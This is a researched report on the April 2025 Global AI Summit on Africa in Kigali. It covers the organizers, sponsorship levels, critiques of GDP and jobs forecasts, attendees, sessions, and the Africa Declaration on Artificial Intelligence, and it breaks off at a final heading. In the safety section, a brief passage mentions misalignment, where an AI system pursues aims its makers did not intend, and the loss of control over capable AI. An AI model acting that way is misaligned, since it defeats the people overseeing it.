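# The Global AI Summit on Africa, Kigali, April 2025: organizers, participants and proceedings

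## How the summit came about and who organized it

The Global AI Summit on Africa took place at the Kigali Convention Centre in Rwanda on 3 and 4 April 2025. Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR Rwanda) and Ministry of ICT and Innovation hosted it in collaboration with the World Economic Forum (WEF), which holds the annual Davos meeting. C4IR Rwanda's information sheet for participants, *Global AI Summit on Africa*, announced an invitation-only gathering of 1,000 people: heads of state, ministers, company executives, start-ups, investors, civil society and academics. They were to discuss what African economies could gain from artificial intelligence and what stood in the way. The meeting ended with the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence.

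Three international AI summits preceded the one in Kigali: at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024 and in Paris in February 2025. The Kigali summit was not part of that series, but some participants saw it as the next one. In African Business' *Africa forges own AI path at Kigali summit* (2025), Bilal Mateen, chief AI officer at the health organization PATH, spoke of a "baton pass" to Africa and asked how many such meetings the G7 countries could hold before someone brought up the rest of the world. Within Africa, the starting point was the African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024), which calls for regional coordination and sustained investment in electricity, broadband, data centres and computing power. The summit was meant to build on that strategy, according to Povo News' *Rwanda to host 2024 Global AI Summit on Africa*.

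### The organizers

The WEF launched a network of Centres for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in 2017 to promote what it calls the responsible adoption of new technologies. The Rwandan centre dates from 2020. Benamara (2024) reported in *Rwanda to Host Africa’s First High-Level AI Summit in Kigali* that the network had 19 centres by August 2024 and that Kigali's was the only one in Africa.

C4IR Rwanda's managing director, Crystal Rugege, began as a software engineer at IBM and then spent over a decade setting up Carnegie Mellon University's campus in Kigali. In a 2024 Brookings Institution podcast, *Advancing tech, innovation, and AI governance in Africa*, she described the centre as a partnership between the government and the WEF. She said the terms were "loosely defined", partly so that each centre could follow its own country's priorities. Much of the work she described was for the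 ministry. At the minister's request, the centre reviewed Rwanda's draft data protection law, consulting banks, telecoms operators, small firms and foreign cloud providers before the law passed in October 2021. For the 2023 national AI policy, it worked with the consultancy McKinsey on more than 30 possible uses of AI in nine sectors. So C4IR Rwanda carries the WEF's name and belongs to its network, but it works closely with the Rwandan government and helps write its policy.

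The summit grew out of C4IR Rwanda's five-year strategy, launched in 2024. One of the strategy's three priorities was to raise Africa's standing in debates on AI governance, where Rugege described the continent as "often underrepresented". The centre ran the preparations. It issued the information for participants, sought sponsors and drew up the programme.

Paula Ingabire, the minister of ICT and innovation, gave the project its political backing. She announced it, spoke in the opening plenary and signed an agreement there with the Gates Foundation. Her ministry was formally named as a host only after she had become involved. C4IR Rwanda's *Partnership Proposal*, written to attract sponsors, names the centre as the sole host, "in collaboration with" the WEF. C4IR Rwanda's web page for the event, *Global AI Summit on Africa 2025* (2025), lists the ministry as co-host.

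The WEF mainly provided publicity and contacts. Ingabire made the announcement at its Davos meeting, and WEF staff came to Kigali. The programme lists Jeremy Jurgens, who heads the Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, and Cathy Li, the Forum's head of AI, as panellists. Neither the information sheet nor the proposal lists any funding from the WEF.

Smart Africa, an alliance of about 40 African governments and their partners on digital policy, had close ties to the summit but was not one of its hosts. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, chairs its board, and its director general, Lacina Koné, spoke on a panel at the summit. Smart Africa was also behind the Africa AI Council, whose launch in Kigali had been announced at Davos in January 2025, as The New Times reported.

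### From Davos to April 2025

The idea for the summit became public at Davos on 18 January 2024, in a press release from the World Economic Forum (2024) about its AI Governance Alliance. The WEF had started the alliance in 2023 to bring governments, companies and experts together on the development and regulation of AI. Its three working groups, on safe systems, responsible uses and governance, each published a paper that day. A recurring worry in the release was that poorer countries would lack the data, skills and compute (the specialized chips and data centres that AI needs) to take part. Ingabire announced at the same time that Rwanda would host a high-level summit on AI in Africa "towards the end of 2024". Benamara later described the summit as an outcome of the alliance's work, specifically its aim of widening access to AI.

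Her stated goal was for African countries to reach a shared view of AI's opportunities, obstacles and risks, and then draw up a single strategy for the continent. The African Union published its own continental strategy in July 2024. The organizers still spoke of devising an African strategy that August, but in March 2025 Rugege told The New Times to expect a declaration and concrete commitments on talent, infrastructure and data. The African Union's document had left less room for a second strategy, though none of the organizers gave that as the reason for the change.

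The summit's date also changed. In August 2024, allAfrica gave it as 8 and 9 October. In a Brookings podcast dated 16 October, Rugege invited listeners to Kigali on 3 and 4 April 2025 instead, without explaining the delay. C4IR Rwanda did not mention the October dates in its information sheet or sponsorship proposal for the April summit.

Rwanda was then dealing with an outbreak of Marburg virus disease, a haemorrhagic fever similar to Ebola. The health ministry reported cases on 27 September, eleven days before the summit was due to open, and had counted 62 cases and 15 deaths by 16 October, according to *MWC Kigali 2024 postponed* (Gilbert, 2024). The GSMA, the association of mobile network operators, called off a congress due at the same convention centre at the end of October. It gave no official reason, but Gilbert thought the outbreak was the most likely one. The Global Alliance for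 Chronic Diseases said it had moved its Kigali conference to June 2025 to give Rwanda time to manage "its current health challenges" (GACD, 2024). Mobile World Live also reported international travel restrictions, which the World Health Organization had advised against. Only the timing links the AI summit's delay to the outbreak, and C4IR Rwanda may have had other reasons to wait.

### The theme and its forecasts

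The theme, "AI and Africa's Demographic Dividend: Reimagining Economic Opportunities for Africa's Workforce", stayed the same through the delay. A demographic dividend is the economic growth a country can gain when its working-age population rises faster than the number of children and old people it supports, provided those workers find productive jobs. Rugege argued that Africa has the world's fastest-growing workforce, that AI could make it more productive, and that governments, investors and philanthropists would have to act for this to happen. The programme accordingly covered skills, infrastructure, data, AI models and their applications, entrepreneurship and governance.

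The organizers quoted economic forecasts to show how much was at stake, and the figures changed as the summit approached. In August 2024, C4IR Rwanda expected AI to add at least 6% to Africa's GDP by 2030. In October, Rugege put the gain at $1.2 trillion. The sponsorship proposal and the final web page give the figure as $2.9 trillion.

The first two figures closely match those in PwC's 2017 study, *Sizing the prize*, although the organizers did not name their source. PwC estimated that AI would raise output in 2030 by 5.6%, or $1.2 trillion, across "Africa, Oceania and other Asian markets", not in Africa alone. The United Nations Development Programme's *Africa Development Insights* (2024) had already made the mistake of attributing the whole $1.2 trillion to Africa.

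C4IR Rwanda credited the $2.9 trillion to "Forbes Africa / GSMA". The GSMA had not calculated it. Humeau and Deshpande (2024), in *AI for Africa*, the association's report, took it from AI4D Africa, a programme on AI for development, and the calculation itself is in Genesis Analytics' *AI in Africa* (2024), a consultancy's slide deck for that programme. The method is short enough to set out in full:

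1. Genesis Analytics took the annual value of AI worldwide as $16.5 trillion, using reports by PwC and McKinsey.
2. It took Africa's share of world GDP as 2.5%, and assumed that Africa receives the same share of AI's value. That gives about $0.4 trillion a year.
3. It projected African GDP to 2030 at 5.5% growth a year, then added the $0.4 trillion annually for a second projection, with AI.

Gains of $0.41 trillion a year over the seven years from 2024 to 2030 add up to just under $2.9 trillion, and Humeau and Deshpande also describe the figure as cumulative gains over the period. Reading it as the amount by which Africa's economy would be larger in 2030 overstates the claim about sevenfold.

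The second step is the more serious weakness, because Genesis Analytics did not estimate how fast African firms would adopt AI. It gave the continent what it called a "fair share" of the global total and started the gains in 2024. That total rests partly on PwC's figure of $15.7 trillion, which was a projection for 2030. PwC also expected developing countries to gain less than others because they would adopt AI more slowly. It projected gains of 5.6% of GDP in the region that includes Africa, against 14.5% in North America and 26.1% in China. In its own slides, Genesis Analytics rated data as critically constrained and compute as too expensive for African users relative to their incomes, which also suggests slower adoption.

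Other estimates are hard to compare with this one. The African Development Bank's *Africa's AI productivity gain* (2025), published after the summit, projects that African GDP will reach $5.23 trillion by 2035 with AI and $4.23 trillion without it. The $1 trillion difference is smaller than the organizers' $2.9 trillion, but it is a gain in annual output, and so more than twice the $0.4 trillion a year behind their figure. The bank made it conditional on infrastructure, skills, usable data and capital. Among the lower estimates, Avni (2024), in *A Blueprint for a New Era of African Innovation*, gave Google's figure of over $30 billion, while McKinsey's *Africa's gen AI potential* gives $61 billion to $103 billion for generative AI alone, the kind that produces text and images. The forecasts vary so widely that they support little more than the statement that AI could be worth a good deal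 to Africa if its economies can use it.

Because the summit was about the workforce, its jobs forecast matters more than the trillions. The organizers promise on their web page that 500,000 new jobs will be created a year and 11 million people lifted out of poverty. Both figures come from the same slides. Genesis Analytics multiplied the extra growth it expected, 3.5% in this part of the calculation, by an African Development Bank rule of thumb that each 1% of GDP growth cuts poverty by 0.74%. Applied to about 410 million poor people, that yields roughly 11 million a year, but the organizers left out "a year". Genesis Analytics calculated the jobs figure by a similar multiplication. It never examined which jobs AI would create and which it would eliminate, so the figure doesn't help answer the question the summit's theme raised. The figure is also small, since more than 20 million young Africans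 will enter the workforce every year until 2050, according to the Wheeler Institute's *AI for Africa*, and half a million jobs would cover at most one in forty of them.

Menzi Ndhlovu, an analyst at the consultancy Signal Risk in Cape Town, raised a more basic objection in African Business, asking whether Africa had the capacity to focus on AI while it was still short of telephone and electricity infrastructure. Rugege largely agreed that infrastructure came first. In the Brookings podcast she put power and connectivity first and affordable devices second, and she cited Rwanda, where about 97% of the population had access to broadband, as evidence that a government could provide the necessary infrastructure. They differed over whether a continent-wide push on AI should wait for it.

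### Sponsors and publicity

C4IR Rwanda looked to sponsors to help pay for the summit. Its proposal, which Rwanda's embassy in Washington put on its website, offered four levels of partnership:

| Level | Price | Maximum number of partners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than $600,000 | 2 |
| 2 | $300,000 | 2 |
| 3 | $150,000 | 3 |
| 4 | $40,000 | No limit given |

Every package included a logo on the website and access to a "Partners Village". The more expensive ones also included a part in the opening plenary, opening remarks or a speaker role. C4IR Rwanda also offered side events, exhibition booths, extra badges for clients and the naming of rooms. Filling the three capped levels at list price would have raised at least $2.25 million, but the proposal does not record who bought what. Conferences of this kind commonly sell speaking slots, but the practice means that an outsider cannot tell from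 the programme whether the organizers chose a speaker or a sponsor's package included the slot.

The Mastercard Foundation describes itself in *Global AI Summit on Africa* as the supporter of a session for young innovators, where Daniel Hailu, its executive director for pan-African programmes, gave the opening remarks. The organizers' programme confirms that the foundation was the session's partner but doesn't specify a sponsorship package or sum.

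The Rwandan state also paid attention to how the summit was seen in the United States. American law requires firms that do publicity or lobbying there for foreign governments to register with the Justice Department and file copies of what they distribute. One such firm is Yorktown Solutions, registrant number 6491 (*Supplemental Statement*, 2026). On 6 April 2025, two days after the summit closed, it filed a copy of the organizers' web page and a newspaper article, *Rwanda signs $7.5m deal with Gates Foundation to launch AI hub* (Sugira, 2025). A notice on each identifies the client as the Rwanda Development Board, the government agency that promotes investment in the country. Since both filings date from after the meeting, they are evidence that Yorktown publicized its results in America, but not that the firm helped organize it.

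## Who attended and what the sessions discussed

### The attendance figures

Most press reports put attendance at over 1,000, the number C4IR Rwanda had planned for. That figure was published before the summit began. The New Times' *Inaugural Global AI Summit on Africa opens in Kigali* reported it along with figures of 95 countries and more than 100 AI enterprises, and the World Economic Forum's *Why young people will shape Africa's AI future* (2025) repeated similar numbers afterwards. These are probably the organizers' estimates rather than a count of attendees.

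Sabiiti's *Global AI Summit on Africa Opens in Rwanda With Ambitious Commitments* reported attendance of "over 1,6000", presumably a misprint for 1,600. The article also wrongly dates the summit to March, so its figure deserves little weight. Chinasa Okolo, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, took part in the summit and put attendance at almost 2,000 in *AI is not Africa's savior* (2025).

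By 6 April, C4IR Rwanda claimed on its web page that more than 2,000 delegates had attended, over 1,000 of them from abroad. It also counted more than 400 students and young innovators and at least 97 nationalities. The centre did not explain how it counted, but its total is probably the best available because it handled registration and published the total after the event, and Okolo's figure is close to it. The counts of 95 countries and 97 nationalities may differ because some delegates work in one country and hold a passport from another.

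### Who took part

The organizers' programme lists the scheduled speakers, and reporters or other participants confirm that many of them attended. For example, ENA's *African Union Champions AI for Africa's Socioeconomic Transformation* (2025) names everyone on the presidential panel, and PC Tech Magazine's *Global AI Summit* (2025) adds officials from Uganda and France. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE Delegation Attends Inaugural Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali* (2025) names that country's delegates. The table separates confirmed attendees from people who appear only on the organizers' lists.

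| Group | Confirmed by other accounts | On the organizers' lists only |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of state | Paul Kagame (Rwanda), Faure Gnassingbé (Togo) | |
| Ministers and officials | Paula Ingabire (Rwanda), Musalia Mudavadi (Kenya), Bosun Tijani (Nigeria), Aminah Zawedde (Uganda), Olivier Cadic (French senator), Mohamed Al Kuwaiti (United Arab Emirates) | Jonathan Reid (Barbados), Adolf Mkenda (Tanzania) |
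| Multilateral bodies | Mahmoud Ali Youssouf and Lerato Mataboge (African Union Commission), Doreen Bogdan-Martin (International Telecommunication Union), Amandeep Singh Gill (United Nations), Wamkele Mene (African Continental Free Trade Area) | Claver Gatete (UN Economic Commission for Africa) |
| Companies | Strive Masiyiwa and Hardy Pemhiwa (Cassava), Alex Okosi and Wambui Kinya (Google), James Mwangi (Equity Group), Fred Swaniker (Sand Technologies) | Ali Al Amine (G42), Annick Sakho (Oracle), Sam Altman (OpenAI), Eric Schmidt (formerly Google) |
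| Funders | Bill Gates, by video, and Trevor Mundel (Gates Foundation), Daniel Hailu (Mastercard Foundation) | Tariq Khokhar and Rachel McKendry (Wellcome) |
| Civil society and research | Rebecca Finlay and Stephanie Ifayemi (Partnership on AI), Chinasa Okolo (Brookings) | Joy Buolamwini (Algorithmic Justice League) |

allAfrica reported that Gates spoke "virtually". The programme lists Altman for remarks on the first afternoon, but published accounts by reporters and participants do not mention him, so the listing is weak evidence that he spoke, in person or by video.

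The summit apparently had three co-chairs: Mataboge, the African Union's commissioner for infrastructure and energy; Senait Fisseha of the Susan Thompson Buffett Foundation, who was also due to moderate the presidential panel; and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. Manyika published an essay for the opening day, but the press reports quote other people from Google, not him.

Okolo saw few representatives of European and North American development agencies, which fund much of the AI work in Africa, and few African Union staff apart from Youssouf and Mataboge. She attributed the low turnout to Rwanda's conflict with the Democratic Republic of Congo. Aid cuts may also have contributed. Gates said in his address that some countries were reducing their commitments to global health and development. Private foundations did attend.

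### The seven themes

The New Times counted more than 20 sessions over the two days, and Xinhua's *Leaders call for innovation, connectivity, equity at Africa's first AI summit* also mentioned an investment roundtable and a research colloquium. C4IR Rwanda grouped the programme under seven themes.

| Theme | What the organizers meant by it | Where it came up |
|---|---|---|
| People | Jobs, skills and the movement of talent | Session for young innovators |
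| Infrastructure | Barriers to adoption, foundations for the future | Presidential panel, session on building AI capabilities |
| Data | Adoption, equity and sovereignty | Session on data strategy |
| AI models | Gaps in language, culture and context | Remarks by Masiyiwa and Google on African languages |
| AI applications | Uses that change industries and societies | Sessions on health and agriculture |
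| Entrepreneurship | Talent, knowledge and capital for new firms | Investment roundtable, start-ups at the venue |
| Governance | Trust and the protection of citizens | Trust and safety panel, closing governance panel |

### The opening plenary

The first session, on the morning of 3 April, was called "Africa and the AI opportunity". Rugege welcomed the participants and Mataboge gave the keynote, which the African Union published in full. She began with work already under way, saying that start-ups in the health supply chain had helped track nearly 98 million vaccines and that others had given more than 33 million small farmers access to essential information.

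Most of her argument was about risks. Without African expertise and good local data, she said, AI systems built elsewhere would worsen existing biases, undermine national sovereignty and spread disinformation and hate speech, which could threaten peace. She also objected that whole regions had no part in drafting international AI norms. She proposed that African governments help write the rules and that the world share AI resources more fairly.

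Gates said AI could identify high-risk pregnancies in rural areas so that the women reach better care in time, help farmers understand the weather, and help citizens deal with government paperwork.

Tih (2025), in *Africa's Innovation Potential Takes Center Stage at Kigali AI Summit*, reported on the panel that followed. Jeremy Jurgens of the WEF wanted investment in talent, computing infrastructure, datasets in local languages and energy for data centres. Mwangi, who runs the banking group Equity, expected the largest change to come when small and medium-sized firms adopt AI. Mene pointed to the free trade area's new protocol on digital trade, which has provisions on emerging technologies. Tijani, Nigeria's minister for the digital economy, urged governments to decide what they wanted from AI, and what they could contribute, before looking for foreign partners. He argued that they could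 not otherwise collaborate without compromising their sovereignty.

Ingabire, on the same panel, said of encouraging innovation and overseeing it, "For us, these two things coexist." She gave the example of Rwanda's national AI policy, which addresses bias and discrimination and comes with ethical guidelines for the design and use of AI in every industry.

### The presidential panel

Ingabire also had the opening remarks in the next session, which brought together Kagame, Gnassingbé, Youssouf, Mudavadi, Bogdan-Martin and Masiyiwa.

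In his speech, Kagame regretted that geopolitical competition was overshadowing AI and that only a few countries were developing it. "Africa cannot afford to be left behind, once again playing catch-up," he said. He named three areas for investment:

1. Digital infrastructure, because nobody can deploy AI without reliable power and fast internet.
2. The workforce. Africa needs its own data scientists, engineers and cybersecurity experts, he said, before adding that it already has them.
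3. Continental integration. Entrepreneurs struggle to expand because rules differ from country to country, and closer integration would help governments both to align those rules and to raise money together.

Towards the end, he warned against letting AI too far into politics. He said that something good might come of it, but so might "terrible things". He did not give an example or propose a rule.

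*Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa* (Ochieng, 2025), written for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), quotes him as saying that Africa must not be "just a market for AI". The sentence is not in the published speech, though he may have said it in the discussion.

Gnassingbé was more worried about inequality within African countries. Xinhua quoted him as saying that AI could end up serving "a connected urban minority" and leave out informal workers and rural young people. He wanted governments to concentrate on a few sectors, such as health, education and agriculture. According to BB Kigali FM, he also wanted them to develop African technology and stop relying on that of others. Youssouf, by contrast, asked for partnerships that would transfer technology and knowledge to the continent.

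Sabiiti reported the other contributions. Bogdan-Martin noted that 17 of 54 African countries had an AI policy and called that progress. Mudavadi wanted data centres to use green energy, particularly geothermal power. Masiyiwa, whose company Cassava was about to install AI chips in South Africa, announced plans for language models in African languages, starting with Kinyarwanda and Swahili.

### The afternoon sessions

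After lunch the programme had three sessions at once. One was about how governments and companies could build AI capabilities together, and its listed speakers included Pemhiwa, Gill, Al Amine and the WEF's Cathy Li.

Another session dealt with data. Amutorine's *Reflections from Kigali* describes what two of its speakers argued. Lacina Koné of Smart Africa asked for "useful AI, not just powerful AI" and said governments should use regulation to promote development as well as to punish. He recommended regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test new products under a regulator's supervision before general rules apply. David Kanamugire, head of Rwanda's National Cyber Security Authority, said his country preferred flexibility to rigid laws. Its regulators weigh an innovation's economic viability, its social effects and how far the law can adapt. They also use data protection impact assessments,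 which examine the risks to people's personal information. Amutorine works for the Datasphere Initiative, which promotes sandboxes, and this may explain why they feature so heavily in her account.

Ingabire had also spoken about data before the summit, in a discussion on 28 March that The New Times' *What the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence means* quoted. She said Rwanda had collected a lot of data by putting government services online, and that the next step was to decide which of it researchers, students and businesses could use. She also announced an "AI Maturity Index" to measure how ready the country and its institutions were, and hoped other African countries would join in.

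The Mastercard Foundation supported the third session, "AI for All: African Youth Voices Shaping the Future". The foundation lists among the participants Hailu, Swaniker, Okolo, Kinya, Claudette Irere (Rwanda's minister of state for education) and Lavender Birike (co-founder of the agricultural technology firm Klima360). This session came closest to the summit's official theme, the workforce. Amutorine's summary of what speakers said about jobs is mainly about training. According to the summary, many young people lack computing power or even a basic device, and existing training schemes often work separately, so courses do not reliably lead to jobs. She does not report any discussion of the jobs that AI might eliminate.

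The later afternoon sessions covered health, agriculture and frontier technologies. The health session was to consider how AI could improve research, disease prevention and the use of scarce resources. Its speakers included Darlington Akogo, founder of minoHealth AI Labs in Ghana, and Bilal Mateen of PATH moderated. On agriculture, the organizers thought Africa could lead the world in digital farming, as it had in mobile money. The frontier technologies session covered combining AI with quantum computing, biotechnology and robotics. The day ended with a reception.

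### The second day

Before the summit, Digital Watch, a site that follows digital policy, published a programme outline that listed health, agriculture, entrepreneurship, infrastructure, national AI strategies, frontier technologies and governance for Friday 4 April. The organizers moved health, agriculture and frontier technologies to Thursday in the final programme.

Friday closed with a panel on "AI Governance and Africa's Positioning Within the Global Context". According to the World Economic Forum, Ingabire said that Rwanda's government was making business-friendly reforms so that the country would be the most attractive place in Africa for investment and innovation. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, was also on the panel. Her colleague Ifayemi wrote in the organization's *Prioritizing Responsible AI in Africa* (2025) that the panel discussed how national, regional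 and global rules could each support innovation in the public interest.

Rugege then presented the Declaration. She asked participants to come to the next meeting with progress to report, such as infrastructure built and companies that had grown.

### Infrastructure first?

Menzi Ndhlovu objected that Africa should deal with telephones and electricity before AI. Kennedy Chengeta, an academic in Pretoria who works on AI, also raised the gaps in electricity, internet access and data in ITWeb Africa's *Africa to shape its own AI future at Kigali Summit* (2025).

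In *The Promise and Challenge of AI for Africa*, written for UNDP, Maxwell Gomera (2025) discussed the opportunity cost of AI. He wrote that a mid-sized data centre uses as much electricity as 50,000 homes, power that could otherwise go to villages and hospitals. Training a group of AI engineers costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which could build schools or train health workers. He concluded that Africa should still use AI, but where the need is greatest: food security, disease outbreaks and the high cost of transporting goods.

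Kagame answered that infrastructure is itself the first part of an AI policy. Okolo partly agreed, writing that taking part in AI requires investment in electricity, telecommunications and education, which would benefit people even if the AI boom collapsed. But she did not want governments to make basic development depend on their interest in AI.

A fibre cable or a larger power station can serve both data centres and households, but a dedicated supply to one data centre does not help a village without a grid connection. Gomera's comparison is strongest where electricity is scarce and supply cannot grow quickly. Elsewhere, a large customer that pays its bills might help finance new power stations. None of the speakers seems to have gone into such detail.

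They also disagreed about money. Donald Kaberuka, a former president of the African Development Bank, argued that the world had plenty of capital. Gomera agreed, and thought the difficulty was getting it from sources such as rich countries' pension funds to African innovators. Akogo told African Business that participants had identified computing power as Africa's biggest challenge. Speaking from a start-up's perspective, he said he had met venture capitalists in Kigali who were looking for investments, but he thought the high cost of running AI in Africa sometimes put them off because it delays profits.

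### Flexible rules or stronger ones

All the speakers quoted from Kigali wanted some regulation of AI. Ingabire, Koné and Kanamugire favoured rules that regulators can adjust as they learn. Chenayi Mutambasere of the Africa Centre for Economic Justice told African Business that Africa urgently needed a comprehensive data governance framework that treats data as an economic asset, and that without one it could lose much of the value of its data.

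These positions are compatible up to a point. A regulator can use a sandbox to learn how one product works with a limited number of users, but even a well-run sandbox cannot settle Mutambasere's questions about who owns the data that companies collect and whether those companies should pay for it.

The positions on cross-border data are harder to reconcile. In their description of the data session, the organizers called for "trusted cross-border data flows" and harmonized regulation, in line with Kagame's argument for integration. Gomera wanted "data sovereignty zones" that would keep data inside each country, citing a Rwandan financial start-up that cannot access its own customer data because the data is stored on servers in Kenya or South Africa. Cassava plans data centres in five countries, not including Rwanda, so a Rwandan firm that used them would be sending its data abroad. A common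 African market would make this easier, while Gomera's zones would discourage it.

There was wider agreement that Africa should help set international rules. Before the summit, Melody Musoni of the think tank ECDPM said in African Business that Africans wanted to be "standard-makers, not standard-takers", and Mataboge made much the same demand in her keynote.

### Safety and misuse

At least two sessions discussed safety. Ifayemi led a panel on trust and safety, which considered the idea of an African AI safety institute. In another session, Jennifer Louie, a UNDP specialist, called for collective action to close the "AI equity gap" with measures suited to local conditions.

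In most accounts of the summit, safety means bias, disinformation, privacy and public trust. These accounts contain almost nothing about the possibility that people could lose control of very capable AI systems, which was a major subject at Bletchley Park. As an example of misuse, Partnership on AI cited an advertisement that a South African opposition party broadcast before the May 2024 election. It included an AI-generated image of the national flag burning and caused public outrage.

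Google's co-chair, Manyika (2025), acknowledged in *Turning AI's Opportunity into Reality for Africa* the risks of misuse and of misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. But he considered the most profound risk to be "missed use", in which people would lose the benefits that AI could have brought them. His examples of these benefits included flood forecasts for 41 African countries and research in Zambia on diagnosing tuberculosis. Forgoing such benefits would be a real loss, though Google also has a commercial interest in wider use of AI.

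Okolo made that point about technology companies in general. At a session sponsored by Google, Sand Technologies and the African Leadership University, she wrote, participants received a report claiming that AI was "the Only Way" to transform critical sectors in sub-Saharan Africa. She considered this technosolutionism, the belief that technology can solve social problems. She was also sceptical of a plan she heard to build a large language model for every African language, because many have too little text to train one. She thought smaller models that run on a phone would be more useful. Google was more optimistic about languages. Manyika reported that its translation service had reached almost 250 languages, with a target of 1,000, and Okosi promised better datasets for African languages.

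## The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence: text and signatories

The summit's main written result was the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, dated Kigali, 4 April 2025. The law firm Deneys noted approvingly in *A is for Africa* that it is only five pages long, including the French version. In the declaration, 52 African states, the African Union and Smart Africa set out commitments under seven headings, from training researchers to a $60 billion fund. None of the commitments is legally binding or has a deadline.

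### Drafting and presentation

C4IR Rwanda and Smart Africa worked on the text with Qhala, a Kenyan technology company founded in 2019 and run by Shikoh Gitau. The Gates Foundation supported them. Etyang (2025), in *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI Declaration at Global Summit*, described the declaration as a joint effort by more than 50 countries and said the three organizations "facilitated" it. Omilana (2025), *Historic Declaration On Artificial Intelligence Launched At Global AI Summit On Africa*, datelined Kigali, 8 April, uses almost the same words. Both articles probably draw on one press release, so this is largely the drafters' own account.

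It is harder to tell whom they consulted. Etyang says Qhala had held round tables with over 30 African ICT ministers, but doesn't say whether the ministers discussed the Declaration. The Kenyan bloggers' association BAKE mentioned consultations across the continent in *African Countries Unite to Endorse Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, but gave no dates or participants. Qhala also had its own interests in the subject. It had contributed to the national AI strategies of Kenya and Nigeria and was planning AI courses for 500 policymakers.

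Some civil society groups wanted a larger role in such decisions. CIPESA, which works on internet policy in eastern and southern Africa, joined Mozilla, Pollicy and others in sending a statement, *Making AI More Participatory and Inclusive for the Benefit of All Africans* (2025), to the summit's organizers and co-chairs. They praised the discussions in Kigali but asked for meaningful public participation in AI governance and for decent AI jobs. Their complaint was about AI policy in general, and they did not describe how the Declaration was written.

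When Rugege presented the Declaration, she spoke of "ambitions to raise" a $60 billion fund, according to The New Times. This was more cautious than the text, in which the fund "will be established".

### The seven headings

AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the full text and credits C4IR Rwanda. The declaration opens with a preamble, followed by three guiding principles, three objectives and the seven headings. The table gives the most specific commitment under each heading, with the verb the signatories used.

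| Heading | Most specific commitment | Verb | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | AI education across the continent and stronger PhD programmes | "shall develop" | Commits |
| Data | A framework for African open datasets and open AI models | "shall establish" | Commits |
| Compute | Regional data centres joined by a continental high-speed network | "shall establish" | Commits |
| Market | An "Africa-first" approach to buying AI | "shall adopt" | Commits |
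| Investment | A $60 billion Africa AI Fund | "will be established" | Commits, but nobody in particular |
| Governance | A platform for sharing policy toolkits and experience with regulatory sandboxes | "support establishing" | Supports only |
| Institutional cooperation | The Africa AI Council | "endorse" | Supports only |

The declaration uses its firmest wording for some of its most expensive promises. Under "Compute", the signatories undertake to provide "distributed sovereign compute infrastructure" for every region of the continent and affordable access for universities, research centres and start-ups. That would be a large change, since Africa has less than 1% of the world's data centre capacity, according to CIPESA's *Why It’s Not Yet Uhuru for Artificial Intelligence in Africa*. The text does not specify the number of data centres, their locations or a target for capacity. It also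 does not define "sovereign", which could mean that governments own the machines, that African companies own them, or only that the machines are in Africa.

The signatories want open datasets in health care, agriculture, education and climate adaptation, and they want to protect African data and share its benefits fairly. Under "Governance" they promise to promote cooperation on cross-border data flows. The text does not require data to stay in its country of origin, so it is closer to the organizers' position at the summit than to Gomera's proposal for zones that keep data inside each country. It relies on compliance with national data protection laws and African Union policy as the safeguard. iAfrica reported that around 45 African countries have such laws and 39 have a working data protection authority. The safeguard is therefore weaker in some countries than in others.

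"Africa-first" procurement could matter a good deal to local firms, because governments are large customers. But the declaration does not specify who counts as an African supplier, or how much more a ministry should pay one. The declaration applies the phrase only to procurement, although *Developments in the internet governance environment in April 2025*, by the German internet registry DENIC, describes an entire continental strategy based on "Africa First".

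The $60 billion fund is the only item in the Declaration with a dollar figure. No state pledged any sum in the Declaration, and the capital is to come from public, private and philanthropic sources in unspecified proportions. Several commentators, including Werner (2025) in *African Leaders Sign Landmark AI Declaration in Kigali, Pledge $60 Billion Fund*, mistakenly took the $60 billion as money that governments had promised.

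The governance commitments are the mildest, although many signatories had the most to do in that area. Signatories "shall support adopting" national AI policies in line with the African Union's strategy. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) counted 13 African countries with AI strategies or draft policies in July 2025, fewer than the 17 that Bogdan-Martin had cited in Kigali. All 13 are signatories, so by that count the other 39 signatory states had neither a strategy nor a draft policy three months after the summit.

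On the workforce, the summit's theme, the signatories promise only to train AI specialists, adapt university courses and teach the public about AI. They make no commitment to workers whom AI might replace, and the text does not contain the words "jobs" or "employment".

### Risk and the African AI Scientific Panel

The Declaration deals with risk in general terms. One guiding principle is that safeguards "must be implemented to prevent harm" and to protect privacy, transparency, human dignity and the environment. The Declaration does not specify who should put these safeguards in place or which AI systems need them. The signatories also promise training to make citizens aware of AI's risks and benefits, and cybersecurity measures for data centres.

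The African Union's strategy is more detailed. Okolo and Raji list its four classes of risk:

- environmental risks, such as electronic waste and data centres' demand for water
- system-level risks, such as bias and poor data protection
- structural risks, such as unemployment and unequal access to AI
- risks to African values, such as misinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge

The signatories align themselves with that strategy in the preamble, but they add no duties to deal with any of the four.

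They also "have regard" to the outcomes of the summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris. This connects the Declaration to the international discussion of AI safety without adopting anything specific from it. The Declaration contains no commitment to test advanced models, report serious incidents or set up the African AI safety institute that came up in Ifayemi's session.

More safety language might not have helped. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), an analysis of AI policy in Africa, concludes that national strategies that mention safety probably promise more than the responsible institutions can deliver. It adds that Africa is not unique in putting adoption before governance.

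The most concrete proposal on risk is the African AI Scientific Panel. Experts from Africa and the diaspora would promote research on AI's risks, opportunities and social and economic effects, and give policymakers evidence. The signatories only "endorse the creation" of the panel, and the text does not specify a host, budget or starting date. DENIC nonetheless reported that the panel "will be established".

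There is no public evidence that anyone had set up the panel by December 2026, though it may be in preparation. No list of members, meeting or report seems to have been published. The panel is easy to confuse with the United Nations' existing Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. That panel has 40 members from all regions of the world, and Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa chair it, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. Eight of the members are African, according to iAfrikan's *The quiet rise of African intelligence*.

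### Why it is not a treaty

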